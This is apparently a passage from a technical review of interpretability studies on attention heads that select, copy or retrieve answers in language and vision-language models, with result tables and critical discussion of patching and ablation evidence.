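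| Option | Key | QK-score | Score with RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.2 |
| B | (1, 1) | 3 | 1.0 |
| C | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.1 |
| D | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.6 |

The QK-score is highest for B, although the head attends most to A. The score can therefore recover information that position would obscure, but it doesn't measure what the head does in the model.

A select-and-copy head also doesn't quite fit the definition of a mover head, because it attends to a newline and can help output the letter B only if earlier layers have stored the option's identity there.

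### How much accuracy the score adds

Tulchinskii and colleagues tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on four datasets of about 10,000 questions each. They used 5% of the questions to find the head with the most accurate QK-score, then tested that head on the rest. Each question had four real options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never the correct answer.

The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B without solved examples in the prompt. CosmosQA tests reading comprehension, and HaluDialogue asks for the best reply in a conversation. PriDe is an existing correction that estimates how strongly a model favors each letter and removes that preference from its answers.

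| Dataset | Model's own answer | Own answer with PriDe | QK-score of the best head |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0% | 62.4% | 63.4% |
| CosmosQA | 80.6% | 84.7% | 84.0% |
| HellaSwag | 38.8% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| HaluDialogue | 51.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% |

The head is more accurate than the model's own answers on all four datasets, by almost 25 points on HellaSwag. But PriDe gets nearly the same accuracy without using the model's internals or the correct answers to the 5% of questions it draws on. Most of the gain in this model could therefore come from avoiding a preference for certain letters. PriDe is less reliable elsewhere. In Llama 2 7B, it lowered accuracy on every dataset, while the QK-score raised it by 6 to 16 points.

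The largest gain was on HaluDialogue in Llama 3.1 70B, from 18.9% to 68.7%. The starting score is below the 25% expected from random choice among the four real options, so the model was probably often choosing one of the two extra options. Those options are never right, so picking a head by its accuracy favors heads that avoid them. The comparison would be fairer if the model's own answer were also restricted to options A through D.

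Other results suggest that much of the gain has to do with format. With five solved examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's own answers were slightly better than the QK-score on MMLU and CosmosQA, but still about 6 points worse on HaluDialogue. After Tulchinskii and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each dataset, its own answers, with no examples in the prompt, were better than the QK-score on three of the four datasets. For the small Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the QK-score was sometimes worse than the model's own answers even without fine-tuning.

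Tulchinskii and colleagues conclude that the middle layers of the model often contain a right answer that never reaches the output. This is plausible, but their result also depends on using 500 questions with known answers to choose one of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads.

### Whether the same heads work elsewhere

In Llama 3.1 8B, heads 16.19, 17.26, 17.29 and 18.9 beat the model's own answer on all four datasets, and 17.24 was often among the best. These heads also did well on a synthetic task of picking the option that matches a given word. On that task, the 20 best heads were at least 98.5% accurate in English, Italian, French and Russian.

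Heads chosen on the synthetic task transferred better to MMLU than to HellaSwag. Averaging their scores gave 61.7% on MMLU, close to the 63.4% from a head chosen on MMLU itself. On HellaSwag, the same comparison was 49.1% to 63.4%. The synthetic task tests word matching, which is probably too simple to identify the heads that help with longer options.

Changing the label symbols worsened the performance of the best heads in Llama 2 7B but had much less effect in Llama 3 8B. The paper's abstract describes select-and-copy heads as unaffected by label symbols, which does not hold for Llama 2 7B.

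Tulchinskii and colleagues also rank heads without using the correct answers. Their HeadScore multiplies the average attention a head puts on the newlines after the options by the share of questions on which its top option differs from its most common top option. A head that puts 0.6 of its attention on these newlines but always ranks D highest scores 0. If it instead ranks each of four options highest equally often, it scores 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. A head with the same total attention but a random top option would also score 0.45, because the formula doesn't measure accuracy. In the three models for which they describe this comparison, the top-ranked head was accurate on real questions, but some other high-scoring heads weren't.

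### Tracing a preference for one letter or position

A model that answers D too often may favor the letter D or the last option. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system for answering questions about scientific papers had this problem, choosing D for 22 of 50 questions. Its developers asked each question three times with the option texts in different places and took a majority vote. This corrected two answers, raising accuracy on their development questions from 85.4% to 90.2%. D was still the last label every time, so the vote reduces the preference without showing whether it is for the letter or the position. Finding out would require shuffling the labels as well, for example by labeling the first option D.

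Researchers have mostly tied such preferences to components other than attention heads. Wiegreffe and colleagues cite work by Li and Gao, who traced GPT-2's preference for A to its MLPs and greatly reduced it by changing one vector. *One Bias After Another* (2026) studied reward models, which score other models' answers, and removed the directions that encode the position of the chosen answer. In one model, this reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points on a set of math questions, but in another it hardly changed the standard deviation on any of the four datasets.

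The order of the prompt also matters, because a token can only attend to itself and the tokens before it. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) tested 21 models on questions that come with a passage of text. Preventing the option tokens from attending to the passage lowered average accuracy by 26.8 points, to 42.5%. Select-and-copy heads should have the same weakness when the options come before the passage, because their keys are at the ends of the options and so can't reflect which option the passage supports. Models also differ in which positions they favor. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025) found that Qwen favors late positions, whereas earlier work had reported a preference for early ones.

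Olmo's letter-specific heads could make a model favor one letter, and in the first layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, all 28 heads give option A the highest QK-score whatever the right answer is. But Tulchinskii and colleagues found that the best heads favor the same option as the model in some cases but not in others. A head that favors A may also be passing on a preference that arose earlier. A direct test of whether the head causes the preference is to replace its output and count how often the model still answers A.

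### Copy heads and labels in visual questions

In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on five datasets of multiple-choice questions about images. They used 48 formats, which combined four kinds of label with different punctuation, and rotated the options so that a preference for one position would average out. The models' rankings still changed with the format. For example, LLaVA-OneVision went from second-lowest to first on the A-OKVQA dataset.

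To see whether attention could explain such differences, they measured how much each head in Qwen2.5-VL 7B attended to each option's label when it produced the answer. A head's margin is its attention to the top label minus its attention to the second. For each kind of label, they listed the ten heads with the largest average margins on the V\*Bench dataset. Four heads were on every list: 14.6, 17.8, 20.8 and 24.21. Rosenthal and colleagues call these copy heads, and compared their combined margin with the model's accuracy:

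| Labels | Margin, A-OKVQA | Accuracy, A-OKVQA | Margin, V\*Bench | Accuracy, V\*Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0.609 | 87.5% | 0.651 | 80.1% |
| A, B, C, D | 0.596 | 87.6% | 0.648 | 79.6% |
| alpha, beta, gamma, delta | Not tested | Not tested | 0.620 | 76.7% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.526 | 85.7% | 0.543 | 75.5% |
| I, II, III, IV | 0.509 | 86.2% | 0.499 | 74.3% |

The correlation is 0.93 on both datasets, but it is calculated from four points in one and five in the other. With four points, unrelated values would give a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 7% of the time. The margin also measures how decisive a head is, so a head that points firmly at the wrong label has a large margin too. When a prompt is easy for a model, the margin and accuracy may both be high for some other reason. Rosenthal and colleagues didn't remove the heads to test this.

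The accuracies in the table differ by about 2 points on A-OKVQA and 6 on V\*Bench. The way text splits into tokens caused much larger differences in other models. Some tokenizers split "(a)" into "(a" and ")", so the bare token "a" never appears. Average accuracy in formats like this was 43.4 points lower for LLaVA-1.5 and 30.6 points lower for LLaVA-OneVision.

Copying might explain part of that drop. The scoring accepted only an exact match, so a model that copied "(a" would be marked wrong even if it had chosen the right option. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on A-OKVQA fell to 3.8% in one format, below the 25% it would have scored by always giving the same valid label. That suggests many of its outputs weren't valid labels, although Rosenthal and colleagues report that failures to follow instructions don't explain the changes in rank. Qwen2.5-VL, the model with the four copy heads, did about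 equally well with the merged tokens. Measuring those heads on "(a)" would show whether they still attend to the label when it is part of a larger token.

### A head that reveals the answer may not cause it

The attention of these heads can identify the right option, but it doesn't necessarily cause the model to output that option's letter. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the best head's QK-score was right and the model wrong on 8.0% of MMLU questions, and the reverse happened on 6.1%, so their answers differed on at least 14% of questions. These disagreements make the score useful, but they also show that the model's output doesn't simply follow the head.

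Tulchinskii and colleagues tested the heads' causal effect as a group by zeroing every head whose QK-score beat chance. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell almost to chance, a larger drop than from zeroing the same number of random heads. In the instruction-tuned version and in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the drop was sometimes no larger than from zeroing random heads. Zeroing the whole group also can't show that the one head used for scoring matters, and zeroing a head can have effects beyond removing its choice of option.

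Wong and colleagues also found that information can be easy to read at a position in the residual stream without the model using it from there. A simple classifier could read the winning option's position just after the last option, but patching the directions it used there hardly changed the output. The same kind of patch had a large effect only at the last token before the answer.

In a more extreme case, *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examined a score for finding heads responsible for socially biased, unfair answers. The score correlated at 0.69 with the fairness label on short responses, but removing the heads it picked out didn't reduce unfair answers more than removing random heads from the same layers did.

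Sun and colleagues have the best evidence that attention to an option can determine the answer. They used questions that a model answered correctly until a persuasive passage made it switch to a particular wrong option. In a Llama 3 model, they restored only the attention pattern of head 17.24 to what it was without the passage. The probability of the right option rose by an average of 42.1 points, compared with 47.3 when they restored the head's whole output. The attention pattern therefore accounts for most of this head's effect on these prompts.

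Head 17.24 in Llama 3.1 8B has the same number as one of Tulchinskii and colleagues' best heads in another model. If the two models are closely enough related for their head numbers to correspond, the same head can be used to read off the answer and also helps cause it. However, the persuasion experiment used prompts on which the model had changed its answer, so the effect may be smaller on ordinary questions. An experimenter could measure the effect on ordinary questions by swapping the texts of two options, patching only the head's attention from one version into the other, and counting how often the output letter changes.

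## Copying to the final position in binding, tracking and retrieval tasks

In the Mary and John prompt, the model only has to identify which name repeats. Other prompts state several facts and then ask about one of them, so the model has to find the earlier word that goes with the word in the question. In such tasks, researchers have found heads that attend from the final position to the answer, much as name movers do, and heads that move information about the answer's location to the final position. Patching either kind of head can change the output, so experimenters need a test that distinguishes heads that move the answer from heads that move its location.

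### Finding an object by the position of its box

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 7B on prompts that put seven objects in seven labeled boxes. A prompt might say that the apple is in Box F and the computer is in Box Q, and end with "Box F contains the". The statements name the object before the box, so the model can't answer by continuing an earlier copy of the same phrase. The model was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

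Path patching backwards from the output gave four groups of heads:

| Group | Size | Where the heads act | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | First mention of the box label | Collect information about that statement |
| Position detectors | 20 | Box label in the question | Pick up the position of the right statement |
| Position transmitters | 7 | Final position | Bring that position to the end of the prompt |
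| Value fetchers | 40 | Final position | Attend to the right object and copy it |

The sizes add up to 72, but the published lists contain 67 different heads because a few heads act in more than one place. The position transmitters are content gatherer heads because they change the value fetchers' queries, and the value fetchers act as mover heads.

To find out what each group carries, Prakash and colleagues patched its output from one prompt into another. Suppose the prompt being run puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. The prompt that supplies the patch puts a book, a cup and a computer in Boxes A, B and C. They changed its question to test three possibilities:

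| What the heads might carry | Question in the other prompt | Output if they do |
|---|---|---|
| The object | Box B, which holds the cup | cup |
| The box label | Box Y, which isn't in that prompt | pot |
| The position | Box C, the third box | cross |

For each test, they trained a mask to select the heads with that effect, then checked the result on new prompts. The object mask selected all 40 value fetchers. The position mask selected five of the seven transmitters and 14 of the 20 detectors. In the position test, "cross" isn't the right answer to either prompt, so copying an answer can't explain the result.

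The evidence that the value fetchers copy is their attention to the object and the effect of patching them as a group. This is weaker than the evidence for the name movers, whose OV circuits Wang and colleagues tested individually. Still, the value fetchers clearly matter as a group, since mean-ablating all 40 lowered the model's accuracy to 19%, just above chance.

The circuit also remains after fine-tuning. In three fine-tuned versions of Llama 7B, the same heads kept 88% to 97% of each model's accuracy when run alone. Two of these versions, trained on arithmetic, had become better at the box task than the original model, reaching 82% accuracy. Inserting their value fetchers' outputs into the original model raised its accuracy to the same level.

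Prakash and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning improved the fetching. But the fine-tuned models computed those outputs with their own queries, so better selection of the object would have the same effect. Patching the position transmitters also produced much of the gain. Inserting only the fine-tuned heads' attention patterns would show how much of the gain comes from selection.

### Pointers that the model looks up later

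Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) give a general description of this kind of two-step retrieval in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token alongside content that may be needed, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, sits at a later token. The query formed from the pointer matches the key formed from the address, so attention copies the payload to the later token.

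They studied Llama 3 70B on stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. The question asks what one character believes a container holds. In one example the right answer is "coffee" and the story's other drink is "beer". The story that supplies the patch swaps the order of the characters and containers, and its answer is "tea". Patching the residual stream at the final colon gave different results at different depths:

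- From layer 34 to layer 52, the model answered "beer", so the patch carried a pointer to the first drink mentioned.
- After layer 56, it answered "tea", so the patch carried the drink itself. This happened in all 80 cases.

The model therefore looks up the drink between layers 52 and 56. The pointer comes from an earlier lookup, which uses the order of the character and the container to find the order of the drink. These patches replaced all or part of the residual stream, so they show when the final position holds a pointer, but not which heads turn it into a word.

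With only two drinks, a signal for "first" or "second" is enough. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists. In their example, the prompt being run says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks about Tim. The other prompt says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks about Ann. Patching the final position can then lead to three different wrong answers:

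| Signal in the patch | What it selects | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | Whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | pie |

In lists of 20 groups, position alone decided the answer only near the beginning and the end. In the middle it accounted for about 20% of the outputs, and many of the rest fell on neighboring groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarized the mixture with a formula for the logit of the candidate in group *i*:

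$$Y_i = w_{pos}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{lex}\,\mathbb{1}[i=i_L] + w_{ref}\,\mathbb{1}[i=i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three signals select. The positional term is a bell curve whose width σ depends on the position. The other two terms each raise a single candidate, with a weight that also depends on that candidate's place in the list. In Gemma 2 2B, the average similarity between the formula's predictions and the model's output was 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting from position alone scored 0.44, worse than giving every candidate the same probability. When the list is long, a mover head's query may therefore combine several signals, as the query in the indirect object task combines a position with a name.

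The reflexive result is ambiguous. "Pie" is also the other prompt's answer, so the patch might have carried the answer itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed that answer to "cod", a word that doesn't occur in the prompt being run. Patching the last layer before retrieval no longer produced the other prompt's answer, but patching one layer later did. The earlier layer must hold a pointer, which fails when nothing in the prompt matches it.

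The same method would work on single heads. Patching a mover head's output should make the model more likely to predict "cod" even when the word isn't in the prompt, but patching only the head's query can't make it copy a word that isn't there.

A query can also encode a rule for selecting an item. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a prompt asking for the fruit in a list. They inserted the queries of selected heads from this prompt into one that asked for something else, such as a vehicle, and the model chose the item that fitted the inserted rule in 86.3% of cases. Inserting the same heads' queries worked nearly as well for professions (83.6%) but rarely for rhymes (4.1%).

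They worked poorly when the question came before the list, because the model can then mark whether each item matches while reading it. The keys can carry the selection in that case, so patching only the queries would miss it. The test shows what these heads select but not what they write.

### Relay heads that carry a pointer to an image

The clearest separation of a pointer from an answer comes from a model that reads images as well as text. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-VL 8B a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked for the letter inside the star, for example. They patched between runs with different images and different questions, chosen so that each kind of information would lead to a different letter:

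| Letter given after patching | What the patch carried |
|---|---|
| The original answer | Nothing that changed the choice |
| The other run's answer | The answer |
| The letter in this image, at the panel that held the other run's answer | A pointer to the panel |
| The letter in this image, inside the shape that the other run asked about | The request |
| The letter in this image, where the other image has the shape asked about here | The layout |

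The model identifies the panel before it reaches the final position. At the word "star", 16 binding heads match the word with the image and record which panel it is. Another 16 heads, which Gandikota and colleagues call relay heads, then copy that information to the colon where the answer begins. When the researchers replaced the values that the relay heads read from earlier tokens with values from another run, the model used the other run's panel but gave the letter its own image showed there in 87.5% of cases. This indicates that the relay heads carried a pointer to the panel rather than the answer.

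They chose the heads on separate examples and tested them on 500 new pairs. When they blocked the relay heads from attending to the text, the model gave the original answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked random heads from the same layers.

The 32 gaze heads then use the pointer to read the image. Patching their queries moved the answer to the other panel in 74.0% of cases. Patching the values they read from the image kept the answer at the original panel but changed it to the other image's letter in 93.7% of cases. The same two patches would be just as useful for testing a suspected mover head in a text model.

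Relay heads are content gatherers rather than mover heads, because they attend to "star" and copy a location that earlier heads stored there. Gaze heads are closer to mover heads, but they attend to parts of an image, which have no logits of their own to raise.

The gaze heads also show why blocking only one route can be misleading. When their attention to the image was blocked, the model still gave the right letter in 88.2% of cases, because tokens between "star" and the colon had also received information from the image. Blocking both routes lowered accuracy to 2.6%.

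When several panels match, the model also has to avoid giving the same answer twice. Its state at the comma after each letter encodes the position in the image up to which the list is complete. Gandikota and colleagues copied this state from a run that had reached panel 4 into a run that hadn't answered yet. In 98.4% of cases, the model skipped the earlier matches and gave the first one after panel 4.

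### Retrieval heads in long contexts

Long documents need a similar kind of copying. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text and asked the model about it. They scored each head *h* by the share of the needle's tokens that it copied:

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

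Here *k* is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set of tokens that the head copies. A head counts as copying a token if it attends most to that token in the needle while the model generates the same token. Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head.

This score measures only attention, not what the head writes. A negative name mover such as 10.7 could pass, because it attends to "Mary" while the model outputs "Mary". *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score can also be too strict, since it may miss heads that retrieve by meaning instead of copying exact words.

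The causal evidence comes from masking the heads. Wu and colleagues masked the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, and every model they tested fell below 50 on the needle test. Masking random heads did much less harm. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) masked 87 heads in OLMo 2 7B, and accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. Masking 87 random heads had no effect.

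Such a large effect shows that the group matters, but not that each head in it copies. Some could be content gatherers, whose removal would also make retrieval fail. Which heads belong to the group also depends on the detection method. Bayram compared two attention-based scores and found that the lists of heads they produced overlapped by only 22% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 47% in OLMo 2.

Lin, Li and colleagues argue in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) that a fixed list of heads is the wrong description because different heads copy at different steps. In Llama 3.1 8B, 238 of the 1,024 heads were active at some step, and an average of 13 were active at a time. The overlap (Jaccard similarity) between the active heads and the heads with the highest average scores was 0.35 for the top 20 and 0.12 for the top 100. Lin and colleagues interpret the lower figure as evidence that even a longer list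 misses most of the active heads.

An overlap of 0.12 means that nearly all of the 13 active heads were in the top 100, since the overlap would be only 13/100, or 0.13, if all of them were. This suggests that the active heads vary from token to token, but mostly within a limited pool.

Lin and colleagues also masked the heads that were active at each step. This hurt performance more than masking the same number of heads from the fixed list. Masking 20 of the active heads lowered accuracy from 100% to 0%, even though other retrieval heads partly compensated. However, the comparison favors the active heads, because the researchers chose them by first running the model and seeing which heads attended to the token it was about to produce.

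None of these studies patched the retrieval heads' queries between prompts, so what the queries encode is less clear than in the box task. Two results give indirect evidence:

- Bayram zeroed the 32 of 128 query and key dimensions that rotary position embedding turns most slowly. Accuracy fell to 18%, compared with 98% for 32 random dimensions. Slowly turning dimensions change little with distance, so they suit a match over thousands of tokens.
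- Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, compared questions that repeated a word from the hidden item with questions that only described it. With the item 32,000 tokens back in Mistral 7B, or 128,000 back in Llama 3.1 70B, the model answered about nine in ten of the first kind and almost none of the second. Descriptions worked when the item was only about 1,000 tokens back.

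Together, these findings suggest that long-range retrieval depends on matching specific words, although queries could select items by category in the short lists that Sen Sharma and colleagues used.

### Recovering the meaning without the exact token

Attending to a name doesn't guarantee that the model copies it exactly. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, gave Qwen3 8B prompts that mention a person and then ask for the name. They stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, but not the position producing the answer. Almost half the time, the model then referred to the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell".

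On two of the five kinds of prompt, the model often gave a wrong name or no name. On those prompts, its late layers attended much less from the answer position to the correct name. When that attention was restored, the model identified the right person in almost all cases, though not always with the exact word. The surrounding words can therefore affect both where the model attends and whether it copies the token or only its meaning. He and colleagues changed attention by layer or by token, so they didn't identify the heads responsible.

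Gandikota and colleagues found a similar split when they asked a model about colored shapes in four languages. Patching the gaze heads' outputs changed which shape the model named but never the language of the answer, which depended on 16 other heads. A head can thus supply an answer's content without writing toward the exact token. A test of name copying should score the name's own token separately from other references to the same person.

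### How much attention goes to copying in ordinary text

Needle tests and box puzzles require copying, so they can't show how common it is elsewhere. Oskin counted where all 1,024 heads of Mistral 7B attend in passages from four novels. About 60% of the attention went to "sink" tokens, such as the first token, where heads put attention that they aren't using to read anything. The rest divided as follows:

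| Where the attention goes | Share of the non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it, apart from the special cases below | 52.5% |
| Content words at least 65 tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation at least 65 tokens back | 17.3% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, quotes and brackets | 5.8% |
| The token after an earlier match (induction) | 3.4% |
| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it (copy) | 2.5% |

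The last row, Oskin's "copy" category, covers attention to earlier occurrences of the current token. A mover head attends to the token that should come next, so the row doesn't estimate how much attention mover heads use. At the final "to" in the Mary and John prompt, the copy category would cover attention to the earlier "to". A mover head would attend to "Mary", which is 12 tokens back, so in the middle of a longer text its attention would count toward the first row.

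Oskin also found 13 heads in layers 15 to 22 that consistently read from useful earlier occurrences of the current word. Copying what followed those occurrences helped predict the model's next token better than copying what followed occurrences chosen by simple text matching. But he didn't ablate any heads, and the census measures only attention, not what the heads write, so it doesn't show how many of the 1,024 heads are mover heads.

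### Comparing the cases

The table lists what the evidence supports for each case. "Query" means the information that determines where the head, or the final position as a whole, attends.

| Case | What the query encodes | What attention brings to the final position | Main causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value fetchers, box task | Mainly the position of the right object | The object | Patching groups of heads between prompts |
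| Belief tracking | The order of the right drink | The drink | Patching the residual stream, not single heads |
| Linked words in long lists | A mixture of position, the word in the question and a pointer to the answer | The answer word | Patching the residual stream, including a test with an absent answer |
| Relay heads, image task | Not isolated; they attend mostly to the shape's name | A pointer to the panel | Patching values and blocking attention |
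| Gaze heads, image task | The panel to read | The letter or shape | Patching queries and values separately |
| Retrieval heads | Not tested directly; probably words from the question | Exact tokens, judging by attention | Masking groups of heads |
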